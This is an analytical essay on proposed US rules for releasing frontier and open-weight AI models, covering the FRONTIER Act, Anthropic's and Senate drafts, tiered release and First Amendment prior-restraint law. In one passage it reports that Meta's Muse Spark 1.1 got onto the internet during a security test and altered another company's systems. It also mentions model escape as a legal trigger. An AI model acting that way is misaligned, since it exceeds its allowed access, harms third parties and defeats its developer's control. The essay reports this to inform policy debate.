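President Biden issued an order in 2023 that set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Shortly before 4 June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, the most advanced ones (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

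By August the administration had written a framework for these reviews. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that participation was supposed to be voluntary, that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and that American open-weight models were exempt.

The reviews may have become less voluntary since then. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

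If the exemption still applies, it is hard to justify on safety grounds. Officials would review hosted models, which a developer can correct or switch off, but skip open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. New Zealand does roughly the opposite when it allows an organism into a secure facility but refuses to approve its release. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, since it avoids slowing American developers who compete with Chinese open models.

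### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page draft they had released in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's main duties largely mirrored those in the state laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

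The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The duties grow with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Spending on AI over three years | Revenue over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report by the day of release; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
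| Large | At least $1 billion | Over $50 million | Also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | At least $10 billion | Over $5 billion | Also hire a government-licensed organisation to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

Registration resembles a permit in that a large developer may not develop or release a frontier model without it, but officials would not judge the model. The company would only have to state who it is, who owns it and whom to contact. If it failed to register, it would pay $10,000 a day, a small sum for a business that has spent a billion dollars on AI.

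The bill gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new public report if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had hosted a model for a month could not simply rely on its first report when it published the weights. But it could publish the new report and the weights at the same time, which would leave officials no time to read the report before people downloaded the weights.

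The Secretary of Commerce could stop a release only by issuing an emergency order. To issue one, the Secretary would have to find an imminent risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident would also have to involve certain kinds of conduct, such as the model helping with a biological or cyber weapon or escaping its developer's control.

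The threshold applies to a "single incident", so it could miss damage spread across many attacks. If criminals used a model to do $20 million of damage to each of 100 hospitals, the total would be $2 billion, but the attacks would fall far short of the threshold unless officials counted them as one incident. The Lacey Act has no such threshold, so officials can act on damage that builds up slowly.

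An emergency order would work in stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem beforehand, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
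3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary can issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but has to make a new finding of imminent risk each time.

If the Secretary did nothing after the first order, the developer could publish within 45 days. With a final order but no renewal, the longest wait would be 135 days. That may be enough time to fix vulnerable software, but another developer might well publish something similar before the order expired.

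A developer could challenge a final order in court, but the judge could overturn it only on limited grounds, for example if it was arbitrary or unlawful. These limits help the government, which otherwise carries the burden of proof.

The bill handles altered models better than most wildlife-style lists would. An emergency order would cover models made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the blocked model, and later models trained in substantial part on its answers. This definition could cover all four descendants of model A in the earlier example.

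But an order that covers a model may not bind everyone who has a copy. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. It would probably bind Hugging Face if Hugging Face kept distributing the weights for the developer after learning of the order. It probably would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the model and fine-tuned it alone.

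The definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". This also leaves room for a developer to argue that its model adds no risk because an existing open model already offers the same help. Another clause weakens that argument, since it excludes publicly accessible information only if people can get it from a source other than an AI model. Congress should clarify the definition, because otherwise developers could release a series of similar models and avoid an order each time by citing the previous one.

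The size threshold could become a bigger problem over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. That is a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill would only let the Commerce Department raise it (see the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A model below the threshold that turned out to be dangerous would stay outside the law until Congress amended it.

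The largest developers would face a different standard, closer to New Zealand's. The licensed organisations would assess whether a developer reduces catastrophic risk enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh the remaining risk. They would assess the developer's safety practices as a whole at least every six months, so a developer would not have to pass an assessment before each release. They would also have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

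Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have overridden state laws on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for frontier models. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version does not override stronger state laws and is the least prescriptive of the three serious bills on frontier AI.

### Asking a court for permission to block

Anthropic has circulated in Congress its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill uses nearly the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also be foreseeable and imminent. The main difference is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model instead of blocking it itself, and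 no other agency could step in.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains why this would be difficult. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators who had examined the model. It would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

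One argument for involving a judge is that a neutral court could prevent an administration from using safety as a pretext. The same department had shut down Anthropic's models for 18 days in June. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic fears rules enforced against itself more than a government too weak to enforce them against everyone. A few weeks in court may be an acceptable delay for hosted models, because a block would still work afterward. With open weights, the government would have to win before publication and might have only days to do so.

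The draft also lets evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Anthropic has called the wording of the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company has also suggested that later proposals will address some of the other criticisms.

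### The Senate draft

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could then go to court.

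Under the Senate plan, the model would stay blocked unless the company won its case or got the court to suspend the decision, whereas under Anthropic's draft the company could release the model unless the government won.

The senators also considered shifting part of the burden of proof to developers. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer that was never asked could still release its model. The negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

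### Two bills from December

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft in early December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. At least one critic has said that the draft would require federal permission to publish a model, but the sponsors describe something milder. If every release already needed permission, the emergency authority would be unnecessary for new models.

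Hashim and colleagues also count the SAFE AI Act among the bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but they name a different bill as the one that requires approval, so the critic's description looks overstated. It could still be partly right if the required evaluations had to finish before release, because a regulator could then delay a model by delaying its evaluation. Maloy wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used, which is consistent with either reading.

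The strictest bill is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would create a licensing system for advanced models and bar developers from releasing one without approval. Of the American proposals, it is the closest to the permit rule that applied to foreign mammals and birds from 1900.

### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe, rather than choosing between publishing the weights and withholding them. Developers could still release most models to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but was useful for science, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved users. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some models might never become safe enough to open.

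The developer would bear the burden of proof, as the importer does in New Zealand. Government AI safety institutes would develop thresholds and tests, because international standards bodies work too slowly. Developers could keep existing models open if those models were low-risk under a credible standard.

The sandbox is the most convincing part of the plan. Vetted downloads are riskier because a single leak makes the model public. When Meta restricted Llama 3 to approved applicants, other users soon re-uploaded it. Medical databases can also leak, but a leaked model can be more useful to an attacker than leaked patient records.

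A voluntary version would also need every capable developer to take part. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic warned in 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July, was free to download. R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, since the benchmarks did not measure weapons risk, but Anthropic's caution had little influence on what DeepSeek published.

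### The rules compared

| Rule and type | Who acts before release | If officials do nothing | Who has to make the case | Standard for blocking or approval | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: disclosure and testing duty | Developer tests the model and notifies the Commission | Release goes ahead | Commission, to restrict a model | Serious systemic risk | Covered, with less paperwork below the systemic-risk level |
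| California, New York and Illinois: disclosure duty | Developer publishes safety information | Release goes ahead | Nobody | None | Covered if the developer and model are large enough |
| White House framework: voluntary hold pending review | Developer submits the model | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | American models reportedly exempt |
| FRONTIER Act (July): disclosure duty with an emergency ban list | Developer publishes a report | Release goes ahead | Commerce Department | Imminent catastrophic risk | Covered |
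| Senate draft: ban list | Developer shows reasonable care if asked | Release goes ahead | Partly the developer | Government judges the model unsafe | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft: court-ordered block | Independent evaluator checks the developer | Release goes ahead | Commerce Department, in court | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | No separate rule reported |
| SAFE AI Act: disclosure duty with an emergency ban list | Developer adopts a framework and gets an outside check | Release apparently goes ahead | Apparently the government | Serious and immediate danger | No separate rule reported |
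| MONITOR Act: approved list | Developer seeks approval | Model stays unpublished | Presumably the developer | Regulator's approval | No separate rule reported |
| Tiered release: approved list | Developer gathers evidence of safety | Weights stay closed | Developer | Credible evidence that risks are under control | Covered |

Only the last two rules clearly stop a developer from releasing the weights before officials have finished their work. The second column can be misleading on its own because nearly every rule requires the developer to do something before release, which lets its supporters call it a pre-release safety law.

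### A leading Chinese model

Suppose a Chinese developer releases a new model in the same way as Kimi K3 in January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws are in force. It starts by selling access to a hosted model. On the seventh day of sales, British and American officials publish the same test results as they did for Kimi K3. The developer publishes the weights 11 days after sales began.

Whether most of the rules apply depends on how much computing the developer used. A common estimate of the operations needed for the main training run is

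*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Many very large models use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time. With invented figures of 100 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens, the result is 2.4 × 10^25. The model would be above the European threshold but less than a quarter of the way to the American one. At the same number of tokens, it would need about 417 billion active parameters to reach 10^26.

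If the model fell between the two thresholds, the developer would have to test it and notify the European Commission. The developer would have no obligations under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, even though the model ranked among the most capable in the world. China's draft export controls avoid this gap by also considering a model's size and rank.

If the model instead exceeded 10^26 operations, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would require the developer to publish one report with the hosted version and another with the weights. The Secretary of Commerce would have four days after the officials' findings to issue an emergency order. The findings probably would not justify one. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks, which is far from proof of a billion-dollar incident. Anthropic's draft would give the government the same four days to convince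 a judge.

Even a justified order might come too late. It takes effect only when the developer receives it, and formally serving legal papers on a company in China can take months. The order would be easier to deliver if the company were large enough to have registered a contact with the Commerce Department. Officials could also notify Hugging Face, which might then have to remove the model, but the developer could still publish it on ModelScope.

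Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would need approval before release, and the government would not have to prove anything in those four days. The approval requirement would matter if the developer wanted to keep American customers. Otherwise, an approved list would constrain it little more than a ban list would.

### A mid-sized American model

OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion parameters. OpenAI reported that training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Such a chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Even if every chip had run at full speed, the total would have been

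2.1 million × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24.

Training runs usually achieve less than half of full speed, so the true figure was probably closer to 3 × 10^24. That is below the European threshold for systemic risk and about a thirtieth of the American threshold.

If OpenAI published the same model in January 2027, it would have very little to do before release:

| Rule | What OpenAI would need to do for this model |
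|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | Nothing specific to this model |
| White House framework | Nothing, if the reported exemption still applies |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval, if the law counts the model as advanced |
| A ban list like the present Lacey Act | Nothing, unless officials had already listed the model |
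| An approved list like New Zealand's | Apply and wait |

OpenAI nevertheless fine-tuned a copy of gpt-oss to find out how dangerous it could become in biology and hacking. It did so under its own policy, and the state laws and the FRONTIER Act would not require a smaller company to do the same with an equally capable model. If that company's model turned out to be dangerous, the Secretary of Commerce could not use the Act's emergency power either, because that power covers only frontier models. The European Commission has more discretion, since it can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

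An American company that adapted a large Chinese model would be harder to classify. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing used in the original training and any later fine-tuning, so the adapted model could qualify as a frontier model. But the Act defines a frontier developer as the organisation that "trained" such a model, and a company that only fine-tuned one could argue that somebody else did the training. Most of the large open models that American organisations released in early 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, so if that argument succeeded, much of the American market for open weights could fall outside the disclosure rules.

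## What would a permit requirement cost, and would US courts allow it?

A permit requirement would make users wait longer for each new model, even if officials approved every application. It might also be unconstitutional. Publishing weights, unlike importing a python, may be speech, and American courts are suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they publish.

### What users would lose by waiting

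The easiest benefit of open-weight models to measure is their lower price. According to CUNY AI Lab, a university group that runs its services on open-weight models, companies charged $12 to $30 per million output tokens for their flagship closed models in July 2026. The open-weight models the lab used cost $0.87 to $4.40. Conffab's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* reports an estimate by the economists Nagle and Yue that moving work to open models wherever that made sense would save about $25 billion a year worldwide.

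Customers have so far passed up most of that saving. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, where switching between models is easy, from May to September 2025. Closed models still handled close to 80% of the tokens and earned nearly 96% of the revenue, according to MIT Sloan. Those shares imply that customers paid about six times as much per token for closed models. Some may not have known about the cheaper open models, but others probably got something from closed models that the $25 billion estimate leaves out, which would make it too high.

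A review would also delay only the newest model, since people could keep using older ones. If a new model increased the possible saving by a tenth (an invented figure), a 60-day review would cost users about $400 million. If every open-weight release had to wait 60 days, open-weight models would go from about three months behind the best closed models to about five.

Other benefits are harder to price. Hospitals can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to an outside company. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) cites a study at a Boston hospital in which Meta's Llama 3.1 matched leading closed models at suggesting possible diagnoses for complex cases. Users of open weights also depend less on a few suppliers. Anthropic's customers lost access to its newest models for 18 days in June, but nobody else could have switched off a copy of GLM-5.2 that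 a company ran on its own machines.

Researchers need weights to study how a model works or how it responds to retraining. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". A permit law could exempt researchers, but the government would then have to decide who counts as one and trust all of them not to leak the weights.

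Open weights have also helped defenders. When intruders attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without sending any stolen passwords to an outside company. SC Media quotes the company's advice that defenders should have such a model "vetted and ready before an incident".

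Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so a 60-day review would have left Hugging Face with an older model. But GLM-5.2 was useful because it did not refuse to handle attack code, which also makes it useful to attackers. Anthropic's alternative, according to The Next Web, is Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models without releasing the weights. That would help only defenders who had enrolled before an attack.

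### The open letter

On 24 July 2026, while American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, a group of technology companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories by 2 August and credits Microsoft with organising the letter, though other accounts credit Nvidia. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations had signed by September.

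The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. They concede that a developer cannot control released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they think prohibition is the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and a few closed models would be single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harms. This last request conflicts with any permit rule, because a permit office has to act before the harm occurs.

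Most of the prominent signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that run them, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, and Hugging Face distributes the files. Google and OpenAI signed the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Only days earlier, OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had argued that open weights discourage investment in frontier models, a claim that Truth on the Market questions.

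### Anthropic's position and its critics

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a post Anthropic published a few days later. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals. He asked for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Models from start-ups and universities that fell below the capability threshold would be exempt.

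Amodei doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. A capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

Mike Masnick (2026), who runs the technology blog Techdirt, finds this self-serving. He argues that if tests catch dangerous abilities regardless of how a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also warns that mandatory testing can become an expensive formality that only the largest companies can afford. On security, he points to open-source software, where flaws have tended to get fixed faster because many people examine the code.

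Masnick's point about distillation is only partly fair. Amodei proposes the crackdown mainly to slow the Chinese government's progress, and relies on testing to prevent misuse. The software comparison is also weak for biology, because nobody can patch the human immune system in a week. The warning about compliance costs is stronger. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails. A closed model could pass because of its safeguards, while an equally capable open model might fail because users can remove them. A rule that formally treated both alike could therefore stop most open releases near the frontier.

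Anthropic would gain from this outcome. It has published no open-weight models, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the company is heading for a stock-market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's position defensible in principle but notes that it suits a well-capitalised company. These interests are a reason to examine both sides' claims, but they don't show which side is right.

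### Why some people still want a gate

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued in Tech Policy Press for mandatory review. He considers publishing weights a business choice that should not excuse a developer from reducing foreseeable risks. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy thinks it would make no sense to test that version less strictly because its weights will be public.

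Unlike Amodei, MacCarthy says openly that the government would have to ban models that failed. He accepts that some people would still get them, but argues that a ban enforced through hosting sites and cloud providers would make them unattractive to ordinary users. He adds that the United States could offer China access to its market in return for cooperation on safety. That access would matter little to a developer that gives its weights away and earns its money elsewhere.

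The best argument for a gate, however, concerns timing. If reviewers delay a safe model, users get most of its benefits later. If they let a dangerous one through, nobody can withdraw it. Let *b* be the daily benefit of a release, *T* the length of the review in days, *H* the harm from serious misuse, and *r* the reduction in the chance of that harm thanks to the review. The review is worthwhile if

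*r* × *H* > *b* × *T*.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model would bring $2 billion in benefits and that misuse would cost $100 billion, and suppose also that the benefits are spread evenly over a year. A 60-day review would cost about $330 million in lost benefits, so it would have to reduce the chance of misuse by a third of a percentage point, far less than the 2% chance that would justify a permanent refusal. The case for a delay is weaker if a foreign rival that ignores the rule would overtake the model after three months, because the review would use up two-thirds of the model's useful life. If all the benefits fell within those three months, the review would have to reduce the chance of misuse by about 1.3 percentage points.

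Opponents deny that *r* would be even that large. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that biological and other unconventional weapons are hard to make mainly because they require materials, equipment and practical skill, rather than because information is scarce. It also notes that foreign open models will remain available regardless of US policy. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner opposes requiring federal permission to publish weights, arguing that countries that want their own AI would build on Chinese models instead. The point about foreign models applies to any national permit. The point about skill could stop being true as models improve, and it does not apply to cyberattacks, which need no laboratory.

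### Publication in return for an antitrust exemption

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes an antitrust safe harbour for leading laboratories that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The laboratories have asked Congress for such a safe harbour so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models.

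This plan requires an evaluation before release, but it also makes developers promise to publish the models that pass. That would preserve some of the competition that a plain permit rule might eliminate. It would not affect developers who did not want the exemption, including Chinese ones. It also creates an odd incentive, because a laboratory that preferred to sell access to its model could benefit if the model failed the evaluation.

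In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) reject the laboratories' request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse. If they are right, the public would get open models in exchange for letting the largest AI companies coordinate.

### Who would pay for compliance?

A safety test costs about the same whoever built the model, so it weighs most heavily on small developers. Suppose a thorough evaluation, including an attempt to make the model dangerous by fine-tuning, costs $500,000:

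| Who publishes | Invented cost of making the model | Evaluation as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| A large laboratory | $1 billion | 0.05% |
| A university | $1 million | 50% |
| A volunteer who fine-tunes an existing model | $140 | More than 350,000% |

The expense would hardly affect the laboratory, though the delay might. The university might do its research on a smaller model or not publish the weights. The volunteer would either give up or upload the model without a permit, and the permit office would have to pursue thousands of such hobbyists.

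A capability threshold would help universities, whose models are usually well below the frontier. Someone would still have to determine whether each model falls below the threshold, so the law would need a cheap preliminary test. If approval of an original model also covered its ordinary derivatives, most volunteers who modify models would not need their own permits. New Zealand charges applicants for its reviews of new organisms, but a government that wanted universities to release open models could pay for their tests.

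Slater thinks duties should depend on what a person knows and controls. His example is a California law that would have made volunteers who maintain free operating systems collect users' ages. After they objected, legislators exempted software that anyone may copy, change and pass on. For AI weights, the same principle supports some duties as well as some exemptions. A developer has full control of a model until publication and almost none afterwards, so duties based on control would have to come before release. Duties based on knowledge would fall more heavily on someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards than on a volunteer who adapts an approved model for a dentist and knows little about its other abilities.

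### Prior restraint and the encryption cases

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which stops a publication in advance instead of punishing the publisher afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

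Danger can sometimes justify a restraint on publication. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. An order against one AI developer could likewise become pointless if another developer released a similar model.

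The closest precedents concern encryption software. In the 1990s, American export rules required a licence to put encryption programs on the internet, because foreigners could download them. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in San Francisco ruled two to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

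*Bernstein* offers only limited support for open weights. The opinion is not binding, because the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The original panel also stressed that it was not ruling on all software. An Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs for a course brought a similar case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, but held that the government may regulate what code does under a more lenient test. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed that test.

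### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, distinguishes weights from source code. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights mainly control what a machine does. Rozenshtein developed the argument with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They observe that nobody writes the weights or can read them. A safety law restricts a model because of what it can do, not because of any message in the file.

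On that view, a court would apply intermediate scrutiny at most. The government would need an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law could not restrict much more speech than that purpose required. The three think a law aimed at mass-casualty abilities would pass. They expect trouble if officials reject every safety certificate without reading it, or set a standard they know nobody can meet. An understaffed permit office might unintentionally come close to rejecting certificates unread.

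Michel Paradis, a lawyer at the firm Steptoe, disagrees in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). Paradis distinguishes an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions, from a language model's weights, which are data representing a body of human writing. The developers choose that writing, and the Supreme Court protects people who compile other people's speech. Paradis argues that it should not matter that nobody can read the weights directly, because nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either. Paradis concludes that courts should apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored law, but accepts that some national security laws survive that test. The argument covers only language models. Under it, a model that predicts how proteins fold would get only the protection given to scientific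 data.

The compact-disc comparison is the weakest step. A player turns a disc back into one particular recording, while a language model produces text that its developers never chose or imagined. But Paradis is right that developers shape what a model tends to say. A rule that refused permits because of the politics of a model's output would clearly be censorship, whatever courts decided about weights in general. The test a permit law uses may also matter, because a law aimed at a model's answers to questions about viruses looks more like a restriction on information than one aimed at its ability to break into computers, which concerns what the model does.

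The public's right to receive information could protect weights even if no developer expresses anything through them. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies partly on that right. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1965, when it struck down a law that let the Post Office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. A Chinese company with no presence in the United States probably could not invoke the First Amendment, but an American who wanted to download its model could try to assert a right to receive it.

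### The safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*

Also in 1965, the Supreme Court decided the case of a Baltimore cinema owner, Ronald Freedman, who had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censorship board. Maryland admitted that the board would have approved the film. The Court overturned his conviction anyway, because the procedure gave the board too much power to delay and suppress films. It held that a system for approving films in advance needs three safeguards:

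1. The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove that the law does not protect it.
2. The censor may hold up the film only for a short, fixed period before the court rules.
3. The court must decide promptly.

Later cases relaxed these requirements for permits that do not depend on what the applicant wants to say. In 2002 the Court held that Chicago could require permits for events in its parks without the *Freedman* procedures, as long as the city used clear standards and courts could effectively review its decisions.

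In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. Without them, a court that later decided weights were speech could strike down the whole permit system, and developers could immediately publish every model under review.

If Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein are right, the government could lawfully make developers prove that their models are safe, and adopting Vagle's safeguards would give up that power unnecessarily. If Paradis is right, the safeguards may not be enough, because the law would still have to survive strict scrutiny. Vagle's approach still seems sensible while the legal question is open, since clear standards and deadlines would also help honest developers.

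The Trump administration's current reviews would do badly on clarity, because outsiders cannot tell which models the unpublished framework covers (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). Calling the reviews voluntary might not protect them in court. In 1963 the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island system in which a commission "advised" distributors not to sell certain books, because police visits and the threat of prosecution backed the advice.

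### Which permit designs are most exposed?

The table applies the safeguards to a ban list like the Lacey Act's, an approved list like New Zealand's, and an approved list redesigned to satisfy *Freedman*:

| Safeguard | Ban list | Approved list | Approved list with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear standard | Weak, because "injurious" has no threshold | Mixed, because officials weigh benefits against harms | A published test and limit |
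| Who must go to court | The developer, to challenge a listing | The developer, to challenge a refusal | The government, to stop a release |
| Who must prove the case | The government, but judges largely defer to it | The developer | The government |
| Wait before a decision | None for an unlisted model | Until officials approve the model | A short, fixed period |
| If officials do nothing | The developer may publish | The developer may not publish | The developer may publish |
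| Prompt court ruling | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Required by a deadline |

If weights are speech, an approved list like New Zealand's would be the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. It fails all three *Freedman* requirements. The power to refuse an application for lack of evidence is useful for an unfamiliar organism, but it puts the burden of proof on the applicant rather than the government. The Lacey Act's original rule for foreign mammals and birds would have the same problem. Applying such a rule to every fine-tuned model would make the problem worse, since thousands of people would need permission to publish harmless work.

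A ban list is legally safer than a permit requirement because most developers can publish without asking. However, an entry that named one model would work much like a court order against one publication, except that no judge would have approved it and it would have no end date. If the entry also covered everything made from that model's weights, a court might find that it restricted too much. An entry based on a model's abilities would be clearer, but if every developer had to get clearance showing that its model fell below the limit, courts could treat the list as a licensing system.

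The design least exposed to legal challenge would let officials delay a release briefly but require them to persuade a judge before blocking it, much as Anthropic's draft bill would. In 1971 the Supreme Court accepted a comparable timetable for imports, allowing customs officers to seize suspected obscene pictures if the government went to court within 14 days and the court ruled within another 60. A permit law could require developers to give officials the weights two weeks before publication. British and American testers produced their first results on Kimi K3 within a week, so they might have evidence of a cyber risk in time. They would find it much harder to prove within two weeks that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.
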